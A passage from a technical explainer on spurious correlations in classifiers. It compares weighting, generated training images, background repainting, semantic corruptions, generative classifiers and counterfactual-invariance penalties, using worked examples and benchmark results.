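ERM relied entirely on colour. Weighting reached the ceiling, and training on generated data came within seven points of it. The two methods tied on the earlier Gaussian data, where the generator only had to learn the means and variances of two numbers.

For the birds, Puli and colleagues tried several sizes of VQ-VAE-2, a model that compresses an image into a grid of codes and turns codes back into images. Classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real photographs, so the paper doesn't report their accuracy. Puli and colleagues think this is probably because the training set was small, at about 3,000 images.

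On the X-rays, the method scored 41%, compared with 37% for ERM and 61% for weighting. The method's score is nine points worse than guessing, though Puli and colleagues describe it as similar to ignoring the image.

### Two causes of the failure

They suggest two causes. The generated images may depend too little on the nuisance once the label is fixed, or their quality may be too poor for what a classifier learns from them to transfer to real images.

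In the extreme case of the first cause, the generator ignores z altogether and draws x from p(x|y), the ordinary training distribution for that label. Nine out of ten "cow" pictures then show grass, even where the recorded background is snow, and a predictor trained on them learns the same shortcut as ERM. The penalty can't help because the recorded z has no connection with the picture, so the critic detects no dependence on z in any representation, even one that encodes only the grass.

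The design of the X-ray generator makes something like this plausible. An encoder turned the middle of each X-ray into codes, and a decoder combined the codes with a border to produce the image. To generate a new X-ray, Puli and colleagues drew codes from a model that received only the label, then gave the decoder those codes and a border from another image. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC, so if the codes capture anything about the scanner, 90% of those drawn for "pneumonia" describe a MIMIC scanner, regardless of which border the decoder receives.

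A classifier that recognised the hospital from the lungs would then be right on 90% of the generated images. This matches the accuracy in the table, though the match may be a coincidence. On real images such a classifier would score 90% and 10% instead of 70% and 41%, so recognising the hospital can't be the whole explanation.

### Accuracy on generated images is no check

The digit classifier scored 80% on generated data, although no predictor can exceed 75% on real digits when colour is uninformative. The generated images must therefore contain evidence about the label that real ones lack. Perhaps the generator drew the matching digit more than 75% of the time. That alone would not stop a classifier that had learned to read digits from scoring 75% on real images. The classifier scored lower than that on real images, which suggests that it also learned something else, such as a drawing flaw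 that differs between labels.

The two scores on real digits imply an accuracy of about 74% where the colour has its usual link to the label and 67% where it does not. On an even mixture the classifier would get about 70%, so testing on generated data overstates its accuracy by about ten percentage points. The same calculation for the X-rays gives 55%, compared with 90% on generated images.

The problem is detectable with the digits because their accuracy ceiling is known, but X-rays have no known ceiling, so a score of 90% would look like success. Puli and colleagues also chose among versions of the predictor by their results on held-out generated data, which can favour a version that exploits the generator's flaws. Testing on real held-out images with importance weights would be better because it estimates accuracy on balanced data without the generator, but it requires the weights that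 generation was meant to avoid.

### A bound on the error

Let p̂(x|y,z) be the generator's distribution, and let the loss ℓ lie between 0 and M. For one label and one nuisance value, the expected loss on real images differs from that on generated images by

∫ ℓ(f(x), y) [p(x|y,z) − p̂(x|y,z)] dx.

The total variation distance is half the integral of |p − p̂|. Both distributions integrate to 1, so the bracket adds up to exactly this distance where it is positive and to minus this distance where it is negative. The loss multiplies each part by at most M. The integral therefore lies between −M and M times the distance. Averaging over independent draws of y and z gives

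|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ M · E[ TV( p(x|y,z), p̂(x|y,z) ) ],

where R is the risk (the expected loss) on balanced real data and R̂ the risk on generated data.

If the average distance is τ, the predictor that is best on generated data is at most 2Mτ worse on real data than the best possible one. The factor of 2 arises because evaluating each of these two predictors on generated data instead of real data can introduce an error of up to Mτ.

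For the error rate, M is 1, so the ten-point gap for the digits means that the generator's average distance from the real distribution was at least about 0.1. NURD's guarantee uses log-likelihood, which has no such M because the loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true label approaches zero. To apply the bound there, one first has to keep the predicted probabilities away from zero.

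For photographs, the bound usually gives very little information. Given equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If a detector can tell them apart 99% of the time, TV is at least 0.98, and the bound allows accuracy to change by 98 points. A faint regular pattern in the pixels is enough to cause this, even if nobody can see it and the classifier doesn't respond to it.

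The bound must hold for every predictor, including one that behaves quite differently when the pattern is missing. If a predictor uses only a representation r(x), the same derivation works with r(x) in place of x, and the distance between real and generated representations may be much smaller than the distance between the images themselves. The damage therefore depends on whether the artefacts are useful for prediction.

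### When an artefact becomes a shortcut

An artefact that is the same in every generated image doesn't help to predict the label. But a generator trained on 45 images of cows on grass and five of cows on snow will probably produce worse images of cows on snow. Suppose that cows on snow and penguins on grass come out blurred, while the common combinations come out sharp. Blur and background together then reveal the label, since blurred snow means cow and sharp snow means penguin. Real photographs are all sharp, so a predictor that learned this rule will call every real animal on snow a penguin, which is the same shortcut that balancing the data was meant to remove.

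Mixing real and generated images creates the same problem even if the generator draws every group equally well. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) studies this case. Suppose we add 40 generated cows on snow and 40 generated penguins on grass to the 100 photographs, so that each of the four groups has 45 images.

| Images on snow | Cows | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 5 | 45 |
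| Generated | 40 | 0 |

Snow alone no longer predicts the animal. But a network that can tell generated images from real ones can classify generated snow as "cow" and real snow as "penguin", and be right on 85 of the 90 images. On real photographs, it would still predict "penguin" from snow, as before.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images cannot remove the link between the label and the combination of background and source (real or generated). The added images don't change the proportions among the real ones, so the background still predicts the label within the real images. The theorem covers only adding images, and also weighting the real images would balance them within their own source. The result matters only if the network can tell real images from generated ones, and Qraitem and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models leave recognisable fingerprints in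 their images.

### Generated images first, real images second

Their remedy is to train the network in two stages, first on generated images alone, with equal numbers in every group, and then on the real data. Within each stage all images have the same source, so the source can't help predict the label.

The generator also differs from NURD's. Qraitem and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that others had trained on a huge set of pictures, and prompted it with "A photo of" followed by the nuisance and the class. The model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of cows on snow, so it isn't limited to the five in the training data. But p(x|y,z) now comes from Stable Diffusion, which has its own biases, rather than from the training data, and a prompt has to be able to express the nuisance. "Indoors" works, but a scanner's effect on an X-ray would be hard to describe.

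The table shows results for SpuCo Animals, which contains images of big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds. The background matches the class in 95% to 99.9% of the training images, and the figures are averages over four strengths of this link.

| Training data | Worst group, real images | Average of groups, real images | Worst group, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 31% | 68% | not reported |
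| Generated only | 51% | 77% | not reported |
| Mixed, generated images fill up the rare groups | 60% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixed, a balanced generated set added | 49% | 77% | 81% |
| Real first, then generated | 60% | 83% | not reported |
| Generated first, then real | 73% | 83% | 89% |

The order of the stages affects results for the worst group, probably because the last stage fits the network to the kind of image it will be used on. Even the best method scores 16 points higher on generated images than on real ones.

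The second stage still contains the original shortcut, so a network could learn it there. Qraitem and colleagues therefore tried group DRO or resampling in that stage, which added about three points to worst-group accuracy across their three data sets. The mixed approach gained far more from such methods when they treated every pair of background and source as a separate group. They raised its worst-group accuracy with the balanced set from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% that two-stage training reached without such methods. Treating the source as part of the nuisance therefore removes much of the harm from mixing, although it doubles the number of groups.

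A test on portraits separates the effect of balance from that of additional images. The network had to recognise smiles, with gender as the nuisance. Worst-group accuracy was 59% without generated images, 70% when the network first trained on generated images with the same imbalance as the real data, and 82% when those images were balanced. When the prompts left out gender, so that Stable Diffusion determined it, accuracy was 78%. A generator's biases can therefore undo some of the balance, and so can its failure to follow a prompt, which is more likely for unusual combinations.

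Qraitem and colleagues also deliberately degraded the generated images with blur, noise and coarse pixels. On a third data set, in which the network predicts gender from faces and age is the nuisance, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 56% to 51% for two-stage training. The two mixed methods started at 37% and 40%, and each fell by about seven points. The 37% and 40% figures had standard deviations above ten points, so the comparison between methods is rough, but training with degraded images still gave a benefit here, unlike in NURD's bird experiment.

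### Keeping the animal and repainting the background

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the animal from the real photograph and generate only a new background. A detector uses the class name to find the animal and draw a box around it. A segmentation model turns the box into an exact outline, and a diffusion model repaints everything outside it. For Waterbirds, they used four prompts, for an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Every bird therefore appears on two kinds of water and two kinds of land, so the label doesn't predict the new background.

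They use these images to train the network's representations in a first stage, rather than as ordinary training data. The network receives two versions of the same bird on different backgrounds and learns to give them similar representations, while keeping the representations of other images apart. The second stage trains the classifier, first with equal weight on all groups and then with group DRO. Small learning rates in the early layers preserve what the network learned in the first stage.

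| Method on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% |
| Group DRO, no generated images | 91.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, no generated images | 92.3% |
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Without the first stage | 89.6% |
| Without the period of equal weights | 87.7% |
| Without the smaller learning rates | 85.8% |

The full method beats last-layer retraining by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Without the first stage, group DRO did slightly worse with generated images than without them, although the runs may also differ in other ways. The repainted backgrounds therefore had no clear benefit as extra training examples, and helped only when the network also had to represent the two versions alike.

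Waterbirds is also a favourable case, because its makers had pasted the birds onto backgrounds. A second data set, MetaShift, is more informative. Its training photographs show cats only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bikes, so the two classes share no settings and no weighting could balance them. A pretrained diffusion model can put a dog in a bedroom because it has learned about bedrooms from other data. On test images of cats and dogs on shelves, Yadav and colleagues' method had a worst-group accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 61.3% for ERM. The best competing method, which recombines parts of existing images, reached 78.3%.

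The method depends on an accurate outline of the animal. If the outline includes a strip of water around a duck, that strip appears in all four versions, and the first stage trains the network to treat it as part of the duck. If the outline cuts off the webbed feet, the diffusion model paints over a feature that helps identify the bird. Yadav and colleagues shrink and blur the edge of the outline before they paste the animal back, which should reduce the first problem but may worsen the second.

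Yadav and colleagues also skip photographs in which the detector finds no animal and discard repainted ones in which it no longer finds one, which can distort the data. In their third data set, of foxes and wolves, the final training set has 90% of the fox images it would have had if none had been skipped or discarded, but only 78% of the wolf images. The missing wolves are probably the ones that are hard to see, and a classifier needs to be trained on those too. They name the quality and variety of the repainted images as the method's weak point and leave better filtering to future work. The approach also has no obvious use for X-rays, because the scanner changes how the lungs themselves look, and outlining the lungs can't separate them from that effect.

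### Damaged images in place of generated ones

Altering images only to compute weights avoids artefacts in the training images. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) do this with the kind of damaged images mentioned in the section on X-rays, which they call semantic corruptions. Cutting a bird photograph into small squares and shuffling them destroys the shape of the wings but leaves water recognisable. If a network can predict the label from the shuffled picture, it must be using the background.

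In a small example from the paper, y is 1, 2 or 3, and x consists of three copies of a number z, with a minus sign on the copy in position y. For y = 2 this gives (z, −z, z). Shuffling the three numbers removes all information about y except the information z gives about y. But z can still be recovered, because the three numbers add up to z in any order.

The method replaces p(y|z) in the importance weight with p(y|T(x)), where T(x) is the damaged image. The final classifier trains only on the real images, using these weights. The weights are exactly right if the damaged image contains no information about the object beyond what z provides and retains everything in z that helps predict the label. If the corruption leaves part of the object visible, the weighting corrects for real evidence as though it were a nuisance. If the corruption destroys the background as well as the object, all the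 weights become nearly equal and training reverts to ERM.

The paper bounds the effect of an imperfect corruption. For each example, the distributions from the two kinds of weight differ by

p⊥ · |p(y|T(x)) − p(y|z)| / p(y|T(x)),

where p⊥ is the nuisance-randomised distribution. Let ε be the root mean square of the difference in the numerator and m that of 1/p(y|T(x)), both on balanced data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total of these differences is at most mε. The total variation distance is half of that, so the risk changes by at most M·mε/2. If the damaged image gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, m is about 7.1, and an ε of 0.02 changes accuracy by at most seven points. The bound for generated images involved the distribution of entire images, while this one involves a single probability per image and can be small in practice. But nobody can measure ε without a record of the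 nuisance.

The experiments used NURD's weights without its penalty on the representation. The bird data had the same 90% link as before, again reversed at test time. The X-ray images again came from CheXpert and MIMIC, but the task was to detect an enlarged heart instead of pneumonia, because accuracy on pneumonia had been low even with a known nuisance.

| Source of the weights | Birds, reversed link | X-rays, reversed link |
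|---|---|---|
| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled squares | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

For birds, three of the corruptions did as well as using the recorded background. For X-rays, the best corruption closed about four fifths of the gap between ERM and using the recorded hospital. The last two alterations in the table, random noise and cropping, were comparisons not designed to hide the object. Random noise still helped considerably on birds, but cropping made the X-ray results worse than ERM, perhaps because a crop often leaves the heart in view.

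The idea also applies to text, for example to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Shuffling short runs of words destroys the meaning but keeps the shared words. Puli, Joshi and colleagues used a model trained on shuffled sentences to shift the main model's training towards examples where the shortcut fails. On a test set built to expose such shortcuts, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.4%, close to the 69.3% that the same method reached when it was given the shortcuts explicitly.

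Someone still has to know what makes the object recognisable, and the paper proves that some such knowledge is necessary. For any learning algorithm, there is a nuisance-varying family in which the balanced predictor is right 90% of the time on every member, but the algorithm does no better than chance on one member when trained only on x and y from another. The proof constructs two families that have identical training data but need opposite predictors, so an algorithm that does well on one fails on the other.

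### The generative model as the classifier

A generative model can also classify images directly, without generating new ones. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train a model of p(x|y) and choose the label for which p(x|y)p(y) is largest. With a diffusion model, they add random noise to the image, have the model predict that noise given each label in turn, and choose the label with the smallest average error. The method doesn't use z.

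It isn't obvious why this should help, because the training data determine p(x|y), including the fact that most cows stand on grass. If the model were exact, Bayes' rule would turn it into p(y|x) for the training distribution, the same predictor that ERM aims for. That predictor would still give the blurred photograph from the first section a 75% probability of "cow". If the backgrounds z were recorded, one could average p(x|y,z) over p(z) and obtain the balanced predictor, but that is a different method. Any benefit without z must come from differences in how generative and discriminative models learn from limited data.

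Li and colleagues argue that once an ordinary classifier can get the right answer from the background, it stops learning from typical images because the loss on them is close to zero. A generative model, they argue, still has to learn the bird because it must account for the whole image. On a data set of online comments, they measured how strongly typical examples still changed each model during training. This influence soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but persisted for the generative one.

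They compared the methods on five benchmarks, without using recorded groups to train or choose models. Camelyon tests models on tissue slides from a new hospital, FMoW on satellite images from later years, and CivilComments on detecting toxic comments. They used a language model for CivilComments. "Shifted" means the worst group or the new setting.

| Benchmark | ERM, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Best other method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
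|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is striking, but all these networks were trained from scratch. The 92.5% for repainted backgrounds isn't comparable, because that network was pretrained on a large photo collection and used recorded groups. On CelebA the generative model has a negligible advantage over the best other method, and on CivilComments it loses eleven points on ordinary data.

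The image models were also larger, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary classifier, but larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. For the comments, Li and colleagues compared models of identical size and design, and the difference remained. Training an ordinary classifier to predict both the text and the label did not help either, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text given the label.

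Generative classifiers can also do worse than discriminative ones. Li and colleagues simulated data with one stable feature, one shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and over a thousand features of pure noise. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each label. When the stable feature varied little within a label, the generative method almost completely ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the stable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. It relies most on the features that vary least within a label, which may not be the stable ones. This agrees with the proof that no method can succeed everywhere from x and y alone.

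Classification is also slow, because every image needs several passes through the diffusion model for each possible label. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

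## Product reviews: when the label depends on the covariates

Weighting and generation both assume that p(x|y,z) stays the same when the link between label and nuisance changes. This is plausible for bird photographs, because the bird and the place together produce the picture. It is also plausible for product reviews when the label is the reviewer's opinion of the product, which exists before the review and shapes its words. It is less plausible when the label is whether readers found the review helpful, because they decide that after reading the text.

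Predicting the opinion from the text is anticausal prediction, since the label produces the covariates. Predicting the verdict is causal prediction, since the covariates produce the label. Puli and colleagues give their nuisance-varying family an anticausal reading, in which label and nuisance produce x by a process that doesn't depend on how often they occur together. When the text produces the label, the stable process is p(y|x) instead. If the nuisance affects the label only through the text, Bayes' rule gives

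p(x|y,z) = p(y|x) p(x|z) / p(y|z).

Let z be the tone of a review. If enthusiastic reviewers used to write long reviews and now write short ones, p(x|z) changes, and p(x|y,z) generally changes too, even though readers still judge any given text the same way.

### Weights that create a dependence

Suppose half of all reviews are detailed (s = 1) and half are brief (s = 0). Readers find 80% of the detailed reviews helpful (y = 1) and 20% of the brief ones. The tone is positive (z = 1) in 90% of the detailed reviews and 10% of the brief ones. Tone does not influence readers, and y and z are independent given s. The text reveals both s and z.

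Tone predicts the verdict in these data. Readers find 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of positive reviews helpful, but only 26% of negative ones. Among detailed reviews, however, the probability of being found helpful is 0.8 whatever the tone, so a model trained in the ordinary way on enough data learns to ignore tone. Its predictions stay correct wherever readers judge reviews this way, even if detailed reviews become mostly negative.

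The weight p(y)/p(y|z) is 0.5/0.74 = 0.68 for helpful positive reviews and unhelpful negative ones, and 0.5/0.26 = 1.92 for the other two combinations. Among detailed positive reviews, the helpful ones have a total weight of 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.54 and the unhelpful ones 0.2 × 1.92 = 0.38. The weighted probability of "helpful" is therefore 0.54/(0.54 + 0.38) = 0.58.

| Review | True probability of "helpful" | Probability in the weighted data |
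|---|---|---|
| Detailed, positive | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Detailed, negative | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Brief, positive | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Brief, negative | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The weights were meant to remove the dependence between tone and verdict, but they have created one at each level of detail. Tone and verdict are now independent overall only because two effects cancel. Positive reviews are still more often detailed than negative ones, but at any given level of detail they are now less likely to count as helpful.

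A predictor fitted to the weighted data still classifies 80% of reviews correctly, because each probability stays on the same side of one half. Its log-likelihood is worse by about 0.10 nats, which is about half of the 0.19 nats gained by using the text. The predicted label would change for some less clear-cut reviews. For positive reviews, the weights multiply the odds of "helpful" by 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, so a positive review with a true probability of 0.60 would get a predicted probability of about 0.35.

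Even a perfect generative model does no better here. In the training data, 69% of the unhelpful positive reviews are detailed, so 69% of the generated ones are too. The generated data have the same distribution as the weighted data, including the 0.58 and the 0.92.

The joint-independence penalty does not fix the problem either. In the weighted data, 83% of detailed reviews are still positive, so any representation that records the level of detail also carries information about the tone. Among deterministic functions of detail and tone, only a constant satisfies the constraint, and accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

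A label can depend on the covariates without any of this happening. In the coloured digits, the digit, which is part of the image, determines the label 75% of the time. But the colour depends only on the label, so the digit and the colour are independent given the label, and p(x|y,z) stays fixed when the link between colour and label changes. A digit that indicates label 1 gives odds of 3 to 1. The colour that usually goes with label 1 raises these to 27 to 1, and the other colour lowers them to 1 to 3. The weights remove this factor of nine, which leaves 3 to 1 for both colours. In the review example, the nuisance is linked to the label through s, a feature the predictor needs, so weighting against that link distorts the effect of s itself.

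### Confounding and selection

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, asked which constraint on a predictor suits which kind of data. They start from stress tests that many developers run on language models, such as replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" and checking whether a review's predicted helpfulness changes. Let x(z) be the text that would have existed if the nuisance had been z and everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all z and z′.

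Nobody observes both versions of a natural review, so training cannot enforce this property directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of it that is observable in ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the nuisance z doesn't affect, although nobody has to specify which words belong to that part. How this stable part relates to z in the data depends on the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect), and they consider two. In the anticausal graph, the label and the nuisance both affect the text. In the causal graph, the nuisance affects the text and the text affects the label.

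Both graphs also allow a link between y and z that doesn't run through the text. The link can come from confounding, where y and z have a common cause. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothes reviewers, and readers of book reviews may be quicker to vote "helpful". The link can also come from selection, where an example's label and nuisance affect whether it enters the data. If a data set covers only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do, genre and rating become linked.

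| How the data arise | What counterfactual invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label produces the text | Prediction independent of z given y |
| The text produces the label, with confounding but no selection | Prediction independent of z |
| The text produces the label, with selection but no confounding | Prediction independent of z given y |

The last row also requires the link to be "purely spurious", meaning that the stable part of the text is enough to predict the label once z is known.

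In the second row, unlike the others, the label depends on the covariates. Suppose again that half the reviews are detailed, but now detail is unrelated to tone. Half the reviews are of books and half of clothes, and in the training data all the book reviews are positive and all the clothing reviews negative. Readers find 90% of detailed book reviews helpful, 50% of brief book reviews, 50% of detailed clothing reviews and 10% of brief clothing reviews. Half of the reviews of each tone are detailed, so a prediction based on detail alone is independent of tone. But among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed, because readers find half of the brief book reviews helpful but few of the brief clothing reviews. A penalty that compares predictions between tones within each label would therefore penalise the use of detail, although detail is the one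 thing the predictor should use.

In this second example, the correct probabilities are 0.7 for detailed reviews and 0.3 for brief ones, and they remain correct if tone is no longer correlated with product type. Without weights, a predictor with access to tone would give a detailed review a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, depending on its tone. Weights of p(y)/p(y|z) change these to 0.79 and 0.70. Under this kind of confounding, the weights therefore reduce the predictor's dependence on tone but don't eliminate it.

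In anticausal data, weighting removes the conflict between the two constraints. It makes y and z independent, so a prediction that is independent of z given y is also unconditionally independent of z. This is why Makar and colleagues, whose graph is anticausal, could apply an unconditional penalty to weighted data.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution is the best such predictor on any distribution that has the same causal graph and label frequencies and differs only in its confounding or selection. In causal data, this result again requires the link to be purely spurious, and under confounding it also requires the stable part and the confounder to have additive effects on the label, as they do in the book example.

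Their graphs leave out the case from the start of this section, where the stable part is correlated with the nuisance. In that case, 90% of positive reviews are detailed, compared with 10% of negative ones, so detail depends on tone. It still depends on tone given the verdict, since the shares among helpful reviews are 97% and 31%. Either penalty would therefore push the predictor to discard detail. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation and say that their procedure is then too conservative. Here the label is instead independent of the nuisance given the stable part, and ordinary training already respects that independence.

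### The review experiments

The penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy. The unconditional version compares the predictions for the two values of z, and the conditional version does so separately within each label. Veitch and colleagues added one of these penalties to the usual loss of BERT, a pretrained language model, at strengths from 0 to 128. They ran three experiments on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

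| Label | Nuisance | Training reviews | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five stars | Artificial ending on common words | 13,315 | Conditional |
| Product tagged "Clothing" | Star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment | 157,616 | Conditional |
| Readers found the review helpful | Star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment | 58,393 | Unconditional |

The label and the nuisance, both coded as 0 or 1, agreed in 30% of the training examples. For the first two labels, the researchers created this link by selecting reviews. For helpfulness, they imitated confounding by using different thresholds of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews.

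The artificial nuisance was a coin flip that determined whether words such as "the" ended in "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". Swapping the endings produces an exact counterfactual, so invariance can be measured directly here. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. With the unconditional penalty, the swap changed at least 2.8% of predicted labels, and strong versions of the penalty made accuracy very low.

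For the natural nuisance, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives at random. The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing label. A plausible reason is that, as with the bird photographs discussed earlier, a network can satisfy an unweighted penalty by using the nuisance to offset the label's own signal.

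The test sets varied in how often the label and nuisance agreed. As agreement rose from 30%, its level in training, the accuracy of models without a penalty fell steeply, and for helpfulness it was worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty lost some accuracy under the original link but did better under the changed ones. The helpfulness test sets used new vote thresholds, which changed what counted as a helpful review of each tone. This setup follows the theory exactly, but real confounding between sentiment and votes is unlikely to match it so closely.

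A further experiment shows that text data sets can differ in causal direction. In the MNLI data set, the label indicates whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" often appear in contradictions. The data are anticausal, even though the sentences might seem to determine the label, because the organisers gave writers a label and asked for a sentence to fit it. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group while slightly reducing overall accuracy, and the unconditional penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair of sentences.

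Even the matching penalty doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because it compares groups of reviews, while counterfactual invariance is defined for individual reviews. When the tone changes, a predictor could raise its score for some reviews and lower it for others, and still produce the same distribution of scores for each tone.

### One constraint cannot fit every data set

The conflict between the two penalties is an instance of a general result. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider data in which stable features of x produce the label and the nuisance may be linked to the label in several ways. If the label produces the nuisance, as in the coloured digits, the stable features are independent of z given y but not unconditionally. If the label and the nuisance have a common cause,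 the stable features are independent of z unconditionally but not given y. The third constraint, that y be independent of z given the representation, fails in both cases because z contains information about the label that the stable features lack.

They prove that no independence constraint on the stable features, the nuisance and the label holds for every kind of link. For any algorithm that enforces one fixed constraint, there is a data set on which the resulting predictor's loss must change when the link does. The theorem does not establish how often such data sets occur in practice.

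In the experiment on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, the network had to recognise a toy's category, and the lighting depended on that category. The training data came from several sources, each with a different set of toys, so the right penalty has to compare representations within each category *and* source.

| Penalty compares lighting conditions | Accuracy on a new source |
|---|---|
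| No penalty (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Across all photographs | 72.7% |
| Within each source | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and source | 85.4% |

Every penalty beat ordinary training, so a wrong constraint isn't necessarily worse than none. But the researchers chose each penalty's strength using validation data from the test distribution, which users seldom have. When they strengthened a wrong penalty, accuracy fell below 40%. On coloured digits, where all sources contain the same mix of digits, comparing within sources as well as labels made little difference (70.4% and 69.7%).

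Another experiment included two nuisances, lighting linked to the category and a camera angle that varied independently of it. With the right constraint for each, accuracy was 69.6%. Swapping the constraints lowered it to 65.1%, close to the 64.0% of ordinary training.

### What it costs to discard a feature

All these constraints remove information, and sometimes that information is useful however the label and the nuisance are linked. Veitch and colleagues give a small example in which x is 1 if the label y and the nuisance z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Whenever x is 1, y must be 1, regardless of how y and z are linked. But changing z can change x, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore x. Similarly, enthusiasm might lead a reviewer to write a longer and more informative review, and removing every effect of tone would remove that extra information too.

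Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing the nuisance can reduce accuracy even when it adds no information. Suppose two features c₁ and c₂ determine the label exactly, as y = 2c₁ + 2c₂, and the nuisance is z = c₁ + αc₂. The only training example has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so z = 1 and y = 2. Many predictors fit this example, and the learning algorithm selects the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters.

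Without z, the learner gives c₁ a weight of 2 and c₂ a weight of 0, because it has no data about c₂. With z, it gives c₁ and z a weight of 1 each, because the squared weights then sum to 2 instead of 4. Since z contains αc₂, this predictor equals 2c₁ + αc₂. It is closer to the truth than the predictor without z if α is between 0 and 4, and farther from it if α is negative. Using the nuisance amounts to guessing the effect of features the training data don't cover, and whether the guess is good depends on the test examples.

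Khani and Liang prove that even if the label and the nuisance z are independent in both the training and the test data, removing z can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features.

In one experiment, a small network predicted from a celebrity portrait whether the person wore lipstick. One version also received a label recording whether the person wore earrings. The experiment used 1,000 labelled portraits, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

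| Group | Share of portraits | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the label lowered accuracy by one point on average. Accuracy fell by nearly 11 points for people who wore both and rose by almost 26 for those who wore only earrings. On comments labelled as toxic or not, hiding words such as "gay" and "black" lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. These losses come from small training sets, and in a similar experiment with pairs of digits the gap shrank with more data.

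The last column shows a remedy. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings label to classify 50,000 unlabelled portraits, then trained a second network, which never received that label, on those predictions and the original data. This recovered most of the average loss and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings. It helped less with the comments, partly because the raters had marked some harmless remarks, such as "username is gay", as toxic.

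Removing one nuisance can also increase reliance on another. When the researchers removed recorded hair colour but kept the earrings label, accuracy for people with only earrings dropped from 37.0% to 33.3%.

### When an unstable feature is worth keeping

Some causes of the label may be missing from the data, and an unstable feature can stand in for them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use a linear example with an observed cause c and an unobserved cause u:

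y = u + c + noise

w = u − c + noise,

where u, c and both noises are independent with variance 1. The feature w has no effect on y, but it carries information about u. The best predictor from c alone is c itself, with a mean squared error of 2. With w as well, the best predictor is 1.5c + 0.5w and the error is 1.5.

The table gives the errors of these two predictors, calculated from the equations, when something changes after training.

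| Change | Using c | Using c and w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to w | 2 | 2.5 |
| u raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| w alone raised by 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping only the causal feature is right when the measurement of w breaks down but badly wrong when the hidden cause shifts, so Zuo and Wang choose the features separately for each new environment. Their method uses many training environments to learn how the error of each feature set relates to simple summaries of the unlabelled covariates, such as variances and correlations. In the example, extra noise raises the variance of w from 3 to 7 and weakens its correlation with c, which suggests dropping w.

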